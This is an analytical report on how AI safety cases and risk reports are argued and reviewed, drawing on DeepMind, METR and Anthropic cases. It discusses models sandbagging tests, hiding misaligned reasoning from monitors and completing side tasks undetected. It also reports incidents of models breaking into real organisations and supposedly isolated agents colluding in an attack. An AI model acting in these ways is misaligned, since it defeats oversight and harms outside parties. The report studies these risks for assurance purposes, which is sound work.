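Here is an invented example. An assessor is initially 80% confident that a model lacks the dangerous abilities, and thinks that whether it has them is unrelated to whether it is misaligned. A model without the abilities scores low with probability 0.95. A model that has them scores low with probability 0.2 if it is aligned, since testers sometimes fail to draw an ability out, and 0.6 if it is misaligned, since it may also hold back. If the model scores low and is aligned, the odds that it lacks the abilities are

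4 × (0.95 / 0.2) = 19,

or 95%. If it scores low and is misaligned, they are

4 × (0.95 / 0.6) = 6.3,

or 86%. The phrase "even if it was misaligned" calls for the 86%. An assessor who thinks there is only a 10% chance of misalignment, and averages over both possibilities, gets 94%. That is a reasonable overall probability that the model lacks the abilities, but it answers a different question from the one DeepMind posed.

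The reviewers object that the case partly assumes what it sets out to prove. To hold back convincingly on tests (sandbagging), a model needs some awareness that it is being tested, and the case relies on the tests to show that the model lacks this awareness. DeepMind's researchers acknowledged that sandbagging was possible, but the reviewers found no attempt to rule it out or to estimate how much it would matter. It might not matter much for a model that really is unaware of its situation, but for a somewhat more capable successor, 0.6 could be too low, and the same test scores would then justify even less confidence.

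A developer could partly test the condition, which the reviewers call "untestable", by training a version of the model to pursue a hidden goal and checking whether it deliberately underperforms on the tests. The developer would still have to argue that a model that became misaligned by accident would behave similarly.

### How strong was the evidence?

Two of the reviewers used the idea of a likelihood ratio to grade the test results in words instead of numbers, on a five-step scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. No result got the top grade.

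| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Doing badly on the tests means lacking the ability | Moderate | Weak |
| The model does badly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model lacks the ability that matters in deployment | Weak | Weak |

(For stealth, the claim in the first row is that the tests reflect the stealth needed for real scheming.)

The reviewers considered removing traces and evading the monitor the most useful stealth tests, because a very stealthy model should do well on both. A model could fail the long strategic task just because it plans badly. Results on the decision-swaying test are harder to reconcile with DeepMind's claim, since the reviewers reported that models of the time swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without detection. In one passage they described this test and one other as barely informative about stealth, and in another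 as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim. Barrett and colleagues later noted that the comparison between model and humans is reversed on two of the five stealth tasks.

The situational-awareness tests cover less than their number suggests. Nine of the eleven check whether the model will edit a configuration file to get around an obstacle, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. The difference is large. Suppose, for illustration, that each failure is 1.5 times as probable from a model that lacks situational awareness as from one that has it. Eleven independent failures would give a combined likelihood ratio of

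1.5¹¹ ≈ 86,

but three would give only

1.5³ ≈ 3.4.

An assessor who starts at 50% would reach 99% in the first case and 77% in the second.

The reviewers published no probabilities or likelihood ratios of their own. They thought any numbers would be highly subjective and hard to combine because the tests overlap. More precise arithmetic also wouldn't settle the main disagreement, which was about whether the tests measure the right thing and whether the results carry over to deployment. The reviewers declined to estimate overall confidence in the top-level claim because the argument still had gaps and unanswered defeaters. The two who did the weighing found it valuable for understanding the evidence but made little direct use of the results.

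These are good reasons not to publish a figure such as 83.7%. But without any numbers, readers can't tell how far the reviewers disagree with "almost certainly incapable". Someone who was 99% confident before the tests could accept every grade in the table and remain 99% confident. The review doesn't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous, and the reviewers don't claim that it does.

### Research paper or deployment case?

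DeepMind could reply, with some justification, that the reviewers held a research paper to the standards of a nuclear licence application. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March without a published safety report (Fortune, 2025). The paper appeared only in May, so the release can't have depended on the published version, although the researchers may have shared earlier results inside the company. To work out the paper's purpose, the reviewers also consulted version 3.0 of the company's Frontier Safety Framework, which treats misalignment as an exploratory area. Google DeepMind dates that version to September 2025, four months after the paper.

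Google DeepMind's later documents don't fully settle the question. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) repeats the claim about stealth and situational awareness and applies the same tests to a newer model. It describes this as an additional way of assessing misalignment risk, and sets no explicit criteria for acceptable risk because the research is at an early stage. Yet it lists misalignment in its results alongside cybersecurity and biological weapons, and concludes that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical level. The new model solved three of the eleven situational-awareness tasks and one of four stealth tasks, although the report elsewhere mentions five stealth tests. Even if the original safety case was only research, its method became part of the company's risk assessment within six months.

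The defence answers some of the complaints well. Nobody expects a research paper to include a full hazard log or a classification of how critical the system is, and some of the reviewers' other objections concern the notation of their preferred method. The reviewers also accept that many of the gaps are typical of the whole field, and they praise DeepMind for publishing an argument explicit enough to criticise. But the paper's purpose doesn't change the fact that its nine tests were similar, and the researchers did state a conclusion about a real model. Much of this dispute would have been prevented if the paper had said whether anyone should rely on it for a deployment decision.

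The reviewers' limited access makes some of their findings hard to interpret. DeepMind may have had a detailed description of its oversight but chosen not to publish it, in which case the gap is in the document, not in the company's safety work. Someone with access to confidential material might quickly resolve several of the reviewers' doubts, or find that the missing analysis doesn't exist.

### A robot company tries to use the case

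In August 2026, Barrett and colleagues published their study of RobotCorp, a fictional manufacturer whose robots work next to people in car factories and laboratories. Its chief executive wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5. Members of the team played safety engineers and a decision-maker, and investigated whether RobotCorp could use DeepMind's safety case as a component of its own.

Google DeepMind's safety case did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to assume a financial threshold, which they set at $1 billion in damage. That threshold would not work for RobotCorp, because a robot that crushes one worker causes far less damage, yet no robot manufacturer would find it acceptable. For RobotCorp, unacceptable harm therefore means a loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty.

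This makes DeepMind's conclusion much less useful to RobotCorp, however confident DeepMind is. Someone who was certain that an agent could never do $1 billion of damage might still think it capable of doing $20 million.

The team also dropped the assumption about oversight. DeepMind's argument relied on controls within the company, which a customer who buys the model doesn't get. Barrett and colleagues concluded that DeepMind's "inability case" was partly a control case, meaning an argument that the surrounding safeguards prevent harm. For RobotCorp they sketched new controls, including checks on all code before it enters the product and physical limits on the robots that software can't override. They kept DeepMind's inability argument as a supporting part of the case but expected to remove it in a later version.

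Because nobody had built or tested the new controls, the team also changed the decision, so that RobotCorp's head of product development would decide only whether to keep funding safety work and would leave deployment for later. The company would eventually need a safety case for the claim that the probability of the agent causing unacceptable harm over the next three months is below one in 10,000. The team allotted a quarter of this probability, one in 40,000, to harm from scheming.

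The new claim is far more precise than DeepMind's, but the team acknowledges that it never derived the one in 10,000 figure, and the evidence for the new code checks doesn't exist yet. The period is also ambiguous. The claim covers three months, but the definition of unacceptable harm covers the lifetime of every product made with the agent's code. If a robot built in those three months injured someone ten years later, two assessors could disagree about whether the injury counts.

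## What changes when a reviewer sees confidential evidence?

The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case worked almost entirely from public documents. The evaluator METR has seen far more evidence, some of it confidential, at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published at least five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, which, like safety cases, argue from evidence to a conclusion about risk. METR repeatedly agreed that the risk was low but disputed Anthropic's argument for that conclusion. The confidential evidence made some of Anthropic's claims more convincing and others less, and the public usually could not tell which.

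### Ten assumptions and one interview

Anthropic's summer 2025 pilot report argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Sabotage here means misaligned autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report gave three main reasons: the models were unreliable at complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide their reasoning during such tasks, and were unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

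For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, a draft review by its own stress-testing team, sample data from its alignment tests, and internal evidence about the models' autonomy. It also answered questions in writing and in calls. The public version of the report left out details of how Anthropic trains its models, filters their training data and changes them between generations. Anthropic (2025) said it made such cuts because some text could help people misuse AI and some was commercially sensitive without enough public benefit to justify releasing it.

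METR thought the redactions were reasonable and found that only a few affected its assessment. These concerned how much more computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, had gone into Opus 4, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR recommended that Anthropic at least summarise this material. The final public report disclosed that Anthropic had shared an estimate of the increase in computing power, so readers knew that the estimate existed and which claim it supported, but not its value. METR had seen the estimate but couldn't directly verify it.

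METR also listed ten assumptions it wanted to make and asked Anthropic whether it could confirm them. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous capability. Another was that the model had never been observed underperforming on purpose, which is close to assumption A in the earlier examples. METR published the assumptions but could not publish Anthropic's answers or say which assumptions Anthropic had confirmed. It had already given OpenAI a similar checklist about GPT-5, and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says OpenAI's answers increased METR's confidence in the test results. Outsiders can compare the questions METR asked the two developers, but not the developers' answers.

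METR wanted to check the answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them. It managed one interview before publication and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. That gives the answers some support, but one employee may not know about a problem in another team.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors read it for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises suspicious reasoning, a model may learn to leave it out. Anthropic first indicated that there had been negligible training pressure of this kind. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An outsider reading the earlier draft could not have discovered that this assumption in K was doubtful.

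METR's main disagreement with the report was that it considered the monitoring and alignment tests weaker evidence than Anthropic claimed, because Opus 4 might act on misaligned goals without ever writing about them. This slightly reduced METR's confidence in the conclusion, but METR still judged the risk low because the model's capabilities were so limited.

### What private answers did to the Opus 4.6 review

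The report on Claude Opus 4.6 had five redacted passages, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the redacted information did not greatly influence its conclusions. Anthropic's private answers to more than two dozen questions had more effect on individual claims.

Some answers strengthened Anthropic's case. METR had a significant objection to the evidence that the company's training exercises didn't reward a model for seeking power, but it downgraded the objection to a minor one after Anthropic shared more results from its automated scan of the exercises. METR also learned that the scan had failed on 4% of the exercises, although a basic human check suggested that these were no more worrying than the rest.

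Other answers weakened Anthropic's case. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 to be very unlikely to have dangerous goals. METR concluded from confidential details about the two models' scale and training, and from its own measurements, that the differences might be too large for this argument to give much assurance. Public readers couldn't see those details, so they had less reason to object.

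Anthropic's report described Opus 4.6 as significantly better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. Anthropic then told METR privately that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model had probably done worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

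These answers were never in the report, so they would not appear as redactions in the public version. Someone who counts five redactions and concludes that only five short passages are missing will therefore underestimate how much more METR knew. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave these answers out.

METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible, but it was "uncertain" about one of the four main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. METR expected models to recognise that many of the test scenarios were artificial. It was more confident in the overall conclusion because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

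Readers can easily count that record twice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer starts at 80% (odds of 4) and assigns likelihood ratios of 2 to the confidential report and 5 to the uneventful weeks. The reviewer's odds are then 40, or 97.6%. A reader who adopts this figure and then reasons that nothing bad has happened since the release might multiply the odds by 5 again and reach 99.5%, which cuts the doubt to about a fifth without any new evidence.

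### Agreement with a conclusion the report didn't support

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that there was very little risk that Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, would lead to a catastrophe by automating research and development. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, who judged whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The report had no marked redactions for METR to assess, but METR saw the survey questions, some internal monitoring results and summaries of how Anthropic had followed up with respondents.

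METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the lowest answer the 16 employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as a probability below 50%. All 16 could have chosen it while thinking there was a 40% chance. Five initially gave a more worrying answer, and Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify what they meant. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in summaries of those conversations, but it never saw the conversations.

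Even a well-informed reviewer can repeat a developer's factual mistake. Anthropic's report stated that none of the five participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of them had never directly answered the question. METR repeated in its March review that all five had changed their answers, and corrected this only after Anthropic gave it more detail.

METR also disputed the step from "the model can't fully automate research" to "the risk is low". Progress might accelerate dangerously if AI systems carried out all the experiments, even with humans still choosing the research direction. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of its own evaluations, and because months of public use had produced no credible report of the model substantially automating a dangerous field.

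"METR agrees that the risk is very low" is therefore true but would be a misleading summary of this review. METR and Anthropic assigned similar levels of risk but disagreed about whether the report's evidence justified them. A later model would lack the months of uneventful use, so if Anthropic made the same argument about that model, METR would have to change its mind about the argument to accept it.

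### What does "the reviewer agrees" tell the public?

A reviewer can vouch for a fact, for an inference from it, or for the conclusion. METR vouched for a fact when it said that Anthropic had marked its redactions accurately in the pilot report. It vouched for an inference when it accepted that low risk along each route to sabotage would mean low risk overall. In March it vouched for the conclusion, even though it was uncertain about one of the main claims.

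METR's reviews rate each claim for the adequacy of the information, the rigour of the analysis, and METR's agreement. This largely separates the three, but "adequacy" mostly means that the developer has explained its evidence clearly and left no easy question unanswered. It doesn't mean that METR has confirmed the evidence. METR had to accept many of Anthropic's statements in good faith, as would most reviewers who can't search a company's records.

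If a reviewer's summary leaves out a condition, that can change how confident a reader is in a safety claim. Suppose a reviewer is 95% confident in the claim, provided that the developer's confidential estimate of computing power is accurate. If the summary doesn't mention that condition, a reader will adopt the 95% figure and trust the developer's estimate without realising it.

How much a reviewer's agreement should reassure the public also depends on whether the reviewer would have disagreed openly. Anthropic could veto publication of METR's reviews in March and May 2026, but METR was allowed to say throughout that a review was under way, so a missing review would have been conspicuous. METR reported that Anthropic's pre-publication checks led to only one minor rewording in March and no redactions in May. A less independent reviewer might still soften a criticism in advance to avoid a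 veto, without readers ever finding out.

The wording of the agreement is also hard to interpret because METR gives no probabilities. Its pilot review calls the risk "low" in one place and "very low" in another. Anthropic treats these as different levels, though many readers would not. According to the Russian-language article *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in its August 2026 report.

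### More access, less to check

METR reviewed two sections of that August report under very different conditions. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

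For the second, much deeper review, METR studied internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR also thought the public report understated how much AI development was accelerating at the company, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported.

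This disagreement makes METR's earlier agreement more informative, since it shows that METR will contradict Anthropic in public. The two positions are still hard to compare, because Anthropic had changed the threshold since its previous report and the positions may refer to different dates. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already, which sounds stronger than "plausible", but she may have meant by the autumn rather than by 15 July.

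METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, gives METR's range as about 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't reconstruct the estimate because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

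That makes the redactions more of a problem than those in the pilot report. If a hidden document contains a single clear measurement, most competent reviewers will read it the same way, so it may not matter much who the reviewer is. If the document is ambiguous, the result depends heavily on the reviewer's background conditions. A second reviewer might report 1.3 from the same data, and the public would have no way to judge between the two reviewers.

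Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing exactly what drives the acceleration would be commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risk METR was worried about. The safety argument is plausible, although it also suits Anthropic's commercial interests. METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

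### Who has a right to see the evidence?

METR saw this material because Anthropic chose to share it. Members of Congress who wrote to the company learned less. They asked about incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems, and after Anthropic replied, the Office of Rep. Casar listed several questions that the company had not fully answered. One was whether Anthropic could now affirm that the three incidents it had disclosed were the only ones.

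Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed a fourth incident in September. The company's first search, of roughly 141,000 test transcripts, had missed a set of transcripts that the company found only while gathering material to share with METR. Preparing the evidence for an outsider had uncovered a mistake, as METR's question about training pressure had a year earlier.

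In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this, as the news agency ANI reported. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first arrangement in October, with METR, and named SecureBio and Accenture as further evaluators. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of things like customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. Much will depend on how broadly Anthropic interprets the last of these. (The November assessment began earlier and under separate terms.)

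These terms are a clear improvement on a veto, but they still depend on the developer's consent. METR acknowledged a similar limit in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered several companies. None of them had a right to approve the publication, yet METR warned that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body within the company's governance, can also demand an external review of a risk report, but it had not done so by the time The Next Web published *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

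The European Commission can obtain confidential evidence without a developer's consent. Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets it demand documents and information from providers of general-purpose models. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself, appoint independent experts, and require access to the model, which can include source code. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, and it sent information requests that month. It can fine a provider that gives incorrect or misleading answers, a penalty that METR's checklist doesn't carry.

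The EU rules also come closest to requiring developers to write down their assumptions. The technical documentation must give the reasons and assumptions behind the main design choices, but it need not include the assumptions behind a judgment that the model is safe. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act goes further. Its signatories tell the Commission's AI Office why they consider a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that justification. They also estimate the probability and severity of harm, though they may use words instead of numbers. Nearly all of this goes to officials bound by confidentiality, so it may help the Commission compare two developers without helping anyone else do so.

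American states have concentrated on auditors. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028, and California's AB 1405, from 2026, concerns a registry of AI auditors. A registry can help the public find out who an auditor is, but a separate reporting rule is needed to reveal what the auditor assumed. An audit can also be narrower than a risk review. An auditor could honestly confirm that a company followed its own safety procedures even if those procedures were inadequate.

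### Saying what is missing

Publishing evidence that explains how to defeat a safeguard or build a weapon would be reckless, even though publishing everything would make assessments easier to compare. Developers could instead state that they have withheld evidence and explain its role in the argument. Anthropic's policy has moved in this direction. According to Webull, the policy now requires the company to disclose any redactions in its public risk reports.

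Disclosing that a redaction exists is only the first half of the proposal. The August 2026 report included a review by Mythos 5, an Anthropic model with access to internal documents. Mythos 5 judged the report mostly candid but criticized Anthropic for entirely withholding the most informative incident. Anthropic accepted the criticism as fair. Readers know that something important is missing, but they can't tell how the risk estimate would change without it.

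A role statement could help two assessors work out whether confidential evidence explains their disagreement. Suppose a developer reports 95% confidence in a claim and adds that the figure would be 80% without one confidential set of tests. An auditor who hasn't seen those tests reports 78%. The two barely disagree about the public evidence, and nearly all of the gap comes from the tests. If the auditor had reported 50%, seeing the tests would probably not close the gap, and the two would need to look for a difference in their priors or other assumptions.

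METR found that some of Anthropic's redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they protected. A developer could also exaggerate the strength of confidential evidence, so someone independent has to read it and confirm that it plays the role the developer claims. Anthropic's policy now allows it to divide the unredacted material among several reviewers, which limits how much any one of them could leak. But if one reviewer sees the capability tests and another sees the monitoring records, each may assume that the other has checked whether the model deliberately underperformed.

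## How can assumptions be written down, tested and kept current?

An assumption can go unchecked even when two reviewers read the same diagram. Graydon (2014), in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context and Its Role in Assurance Argument Confidence*, describes how this could happen with a list of hazards. One reviewer thinks a note that refers to the list merely explains the term "hazard list". A second reviewer, working on a lower part of the argument, reads the note as a claim that the list is complete and correct, and assumes the first reviewer has checked it. Neither checks the list, so the system may go into service with a serious hazard missing from it.

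The note belongs to Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a way of drawing safety arguments as diagrams that originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) defines six main kinds of box. Goals state claims, strategies describe how smaller claims support larger ones, and solutions refer to evidence. The other three hold background information. A context box contains a short statement or a reference to a document. An assumption box contains an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement". A justification box explains why the author included a claim or worded it in a certain way.

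A justification applies only to the box next to it, but a context or assumption box applies to the whole argument below it. This keeps the diagram readable because the author doesn't have to repeat the assumption, but someone reviewing a claim five levels down may not notice a condition that appears only at the top.

### What a context box can hide

An author might link a context box labelled "control system definition" to the claim that the control system is acceptably safe. Graydon points out that the author may be asserting that the system in operation matches the definition, which somebody should check. The author may only be identifying which system the argument is about. Or the box may point readers to a document for more detail, without showing which part of it matters.

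Under the first edition of the GSN standard, context must not contain information that supports a claim. But in a method published the same year, each context box counts as two claims: that the document it cites is what its title suggests, and that the document is good enough for every use of it in the argument. The SCSC's 2021 edition of the standard can still cause confusion, because it allows context to be either a bare reference or a full sentence, and treats a context statement as an assertion. In an AI safety case, the label "isolated test network" could hide a claim, because a reader who takes it for the network's name won't ask for evidence that the network is isolated.

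Graydon proposes using context boxes only to define terms, in the form "X : Y". Readers should then assess the argument as if Y replaced X everywhere. A definition can be unclear but not false, so the argument's author has to put any statement that could be false somewhere else. Graydon reworks a published argument about an insulin pump, in which one context box was a "list of credible hazards". In his version, a context box defines "identified credible hazards" as those in the hazard log, and a new goal, which needs evidence, states that the log contains all credible hazards.

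Graydon accepts that his rule makes diagrams wordier, and he had very few published examples to test it on. The *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel, v2.4*, from the software standards body OMG, takes its definition of context from his paper. But it lets an author leave the explanation blank and refer to another item, such as a document, which allows the kind of vague reference that Graydon wanted to remove.

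### The same assumption in different notations

Suppose a company wants to argue that its tests of a new model's hacking ability can't damage anyone else's computers. Its engineers can wipe and rebuild every test machine, so damage inside the test network doesn't matter. The argument then depends on the assumption that no test machine can exchange data with a computer outside that network.

| Place in the argument | What the author writes | How a reader should treat it |
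|---|---|---|
| GSN context, loose | "Isolated test network" | Unclear: a name or a claim |
| GSN context, Graydon's form | "Test network: the 40 machines listed in file N-12" | As a definition, which leaves isolation open |
| GSN assumption | "No test machine can exchange data with a computer outside the test network" | As true, without evidence |
| GSN justification | "Company rules allow hacking tests on isolated networks" | As a reason for the approach, not as evidence of isolation |
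| Assurance 2.0 sideclaim | The same sentence as the GSN assumption, beside the step from "engineers can rebuild every test machine" to "the tests can't damage anyone else's computers" | As a condition for the step to be sound, with its own support |
| Assurance 2.0 assumption node | The same sentence, with a probability of 0.97 | As an unsupported statement that may be false |
| Assume-guarantee contract | "Assuming that no test machine can exchange data with the outside, the tests damage only machines that we can rebuild" | As a promise that depends on somebody else's |

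GSN and Assurance 2.0 both allow an assumption to stand without an argument beneath it, but in Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby ask an assessor or a subject expert to estimate the probability that the assumption is true. If the estimate relies on data, such as how often sensors fail, they suggest it may deserve an argument of its own. An assessor who converts a GSN diagram to Assurance 2.0 could therefore report a lower figure even though their view of the system hasn't changed.

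In Bloomfield and Rushby's earlier example of a single step, confidence was 0.8 in the subclaim and 0.9 in the sideclaim, with a factor of 0.95 for the inference:

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.684.

This calculation requires a kind of independence. The probability that the subclaim and the sideclaim are both true is

P(subclaim | sideclaim) × P(sideclaim).

Bloomfield and Rushby replace the first term with P(subclaim), which is correct only if learning that the sideclaim is true would not change the assessor's confidence in the subclaim. In their example, the subclaim is that tests exercised a required share of a program, and the sideclaim is that engineers measured this on the code the computer runs, not on the source code programmers wrote. Measuring the wrong version would make the result less useful, but it wouldn't make the tests any less likely to have reached the required share.

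The test network may be different. If one careful engineer set up both the network and the machines, finding out that the network is isolated might raise confidence that the machines are easy to rebuild. Suppose it rises from 0.80 to 0.85. The result is then

0.85 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.727.

An assessor who doesn't know how the two claims are related knows only that the probability that both are true is between 0.70 and 0.80, so the result is between 0.665 and 0.76. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that an assessor should estimate the conditional probability directly when the claims depend on each other.

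Assume-guarantee contracts are useful when different teams write the safety cases for different components. Each team guarantees something about its component, provided that the component's surroundings meet a stated assumption. Here, the network team has to guarantee what the testing team assumes. Guaranteeing only that a firewall blocks direct connections would not be enough, because data could still leave through an intermediary, such as a server inside the network that downloads software updates from the internet.

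A contract can also be circular. The network team might guarantee isolation assuming that the tests never change the network's settings, while the testing team guarantees that the tests won't change them, assuming that the network is isolated. SCSC forbids such loops within a GSN diagram, but a loop that runs through two teams' documents is easy to miss.

### What does the probability range over?

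In *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*, Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021) formalized how context affects a probability. They use "model" in the logician's sense, not the AI sense, to mean a description of a system, its documents and its surroundings that is detailed enough to make every claim either true or false. Engineers know only part of the description that fits the real system, because software can have a vast number of states and the surroundings behave unpredictably. Confidence in a claim is therefore the probability that this description satisfies the claim, given that it satisfies the evidence and a set of axioms.

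The axioms are the definitions, company rules and assumptions in the safety case. In this report's notation, the probability is still P(C | E, K), but K contains only what somebody has written down. The calculation excludes every description that contradicts an axiom, so it in effect gives each assumption a probability of 1.

Nešić and colleagues make an exception for context boxes that refer to a claim argued elsewhere, such as the claim that a testing tool is reliable. They call such a claim an "implicit premise" and give it its own probability. They require at least one implicit premise for every piece of evidence, so that the argument includes doubts about how engineers produced the evidence.

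Their main example concerns a system with two hazards. They assign 0.90 to an inference from a review, 0.95 to one from testing and 0.99 to one from formal verification (a mathematical proof about the software). Four implicit premises, one of which is that the staff are competent, get 0.99 each. The lower bound on confidence in the system's safety is

0.90 × 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.81.

They chose the inputs to roughly reproduce a figure from earlier work, so the 0.81 means little by itself. But the formula gives very different results depending on which kind of box the author chose. If an assessor discovers that the staff were badly trained and lowers confidence in their competence from 0.99 to 0.10, the result falls to 0.08. If the author had put the staff's competence in an assumption box, the result would be 0.82 whatever the assessor discovered, until somebody changed the diagram.

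Two assessors who accept different axioms calculate over different sets of possibilities, so they must compare their axioms before they compare their results. Nešić and colleagues criticise earlier methods because experts gave probabilities without agreeing on what would make a claim true, so the results were subjective and couldn't be compared. Their own method only partly fixes this, because they don't expect anyone to translate a real safety case into formal logic, and two experts can still disagree about when a hazard is "adequately mitigated".

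### A record for one assumption

A box in a diagram is too small for everything a second assessor needs to know about an assumption, so a company can keep the rest in a separate record and put the record's number in the box. Here is an invented example for the isolation assumption.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact statement | From 1 March to 30 June, no machine on test network N-12 can exchange data with a computer outside that network, directly or through another machine. |
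| What depends on it | The step from "engineers can rebuild every test machine" to "the tests can't damage anyone else's computers" |
| Evidence | On 26 February, an engineer who had not built the network tried 200 ways of getting data out, and all failed. |
| Owner | The head of test infrastructure, by name |
| Probability | 0.97, agreed by the owner and a security auditor before the tests |
| Effect if false | The probability of the claim about damage falls from 0.999 to 0.70. |
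| What would show it false | Any reply from an outside address, or any contact with a decoy server whose address appears only in files on the test machines |
| Next check | By 31 May, or sooner after a change to the network, the tools or the model, or a similar failure at another company |

The overall probability that the tests will not damage anyone else's computers is

0.999 × 0.97 + 0.70 × 0.03 = 0.990.

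The doubt is ten times what it would be if isolation were certain. An auditor who is only 80% sure of the isolation can replace the 0.97 with 0.8 and get 0.939, without redoing the rest of the analysis.

The statement has to be this specific because "the test environment is isolated" could mean that the model can't reach the internet, that it can't reach the company's other systems, or that several AI agents can't communicate with each other. Each meaning needs its own record, since an engineer could get one right and another wrong.

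The effect of a false assumption also depends on the claim. If a model assumed to be isolated had an unnoticed internet connection, it could look up solutions to the hacking exercises, which would tend to raise its score. If it scored low anyway, the connection would, if anything, slightly strengthen the claim that the model lacks hacking skills. But it would seriously weaken the claim that the tests can't hurt anyone.

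Naming an owner for each assumption solves the problem with Graydon's two reviewers, because each can see whose job it was to check. The owner should also have the authority to stop the tests. Otherwise, someone who notices contact with the decoy server might spend a week looking for a manager willing to act.

### Monitoring and expiry

This assumption has already failed. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. The following month, METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages during a hacking evaluation, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

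An assumption can therefore be false for months before anyone outside hears about it, and a lack of alarms is reassuring only if the monitoring would probably have caught the problem. Suppose the owner in the invented record starts out 97% confident that the network has no hidden connection. If monitoring had a 50% chance each month of revealing any such connection, three months without an alarm would raise that confidence to 99.6%. If the chance were 5%, perhaps because the monitor watches only the connections that the engineers know about, confidence would rise only to 97.4%.

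Meanwhile, people keep changing the network. Suppose there is a 2% chance each month that somebody breaks the isolation without noticing, and that the monitoring is too weak to matter. After n months, the owner's confidence is

0.97 × 0.98ⁿ.

This is 0.913 after three months and 0.895 after four. If the company wants at least 0.90, it has to repeat the checks within three months, so the expiry date in the record is 31 May for tests that begin on 1 March. The 2% is a guess, but an expiry date based on a stated guess is easier to criticise than one chosen because it was the end of a quarter.

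Some events should prompt a check before the expiry date. DeepMind's outside reviewers listed several, including a jump in capability. Even if the network hasn't changed, a more capable model may find a way out that the previous model couldn't. Failures at other companies should also prompt a check. A developer that was 97% sure in June 2026 that its network was isolated should probably have been less sure by September, unless it had found out what went wrong elsewhere and checked for the same faults.

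Records can also become a formality. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for bureaucratic exercises that rubber-stamp a safety argument, and they cite an engineer's 2008 complaint about safety cases as "shelf-ware". A company with 300 assumption records and no time to reopen them would have the same problem. It would do better to keep 20 records, for assumptions that are both doubtful and important, and check them.

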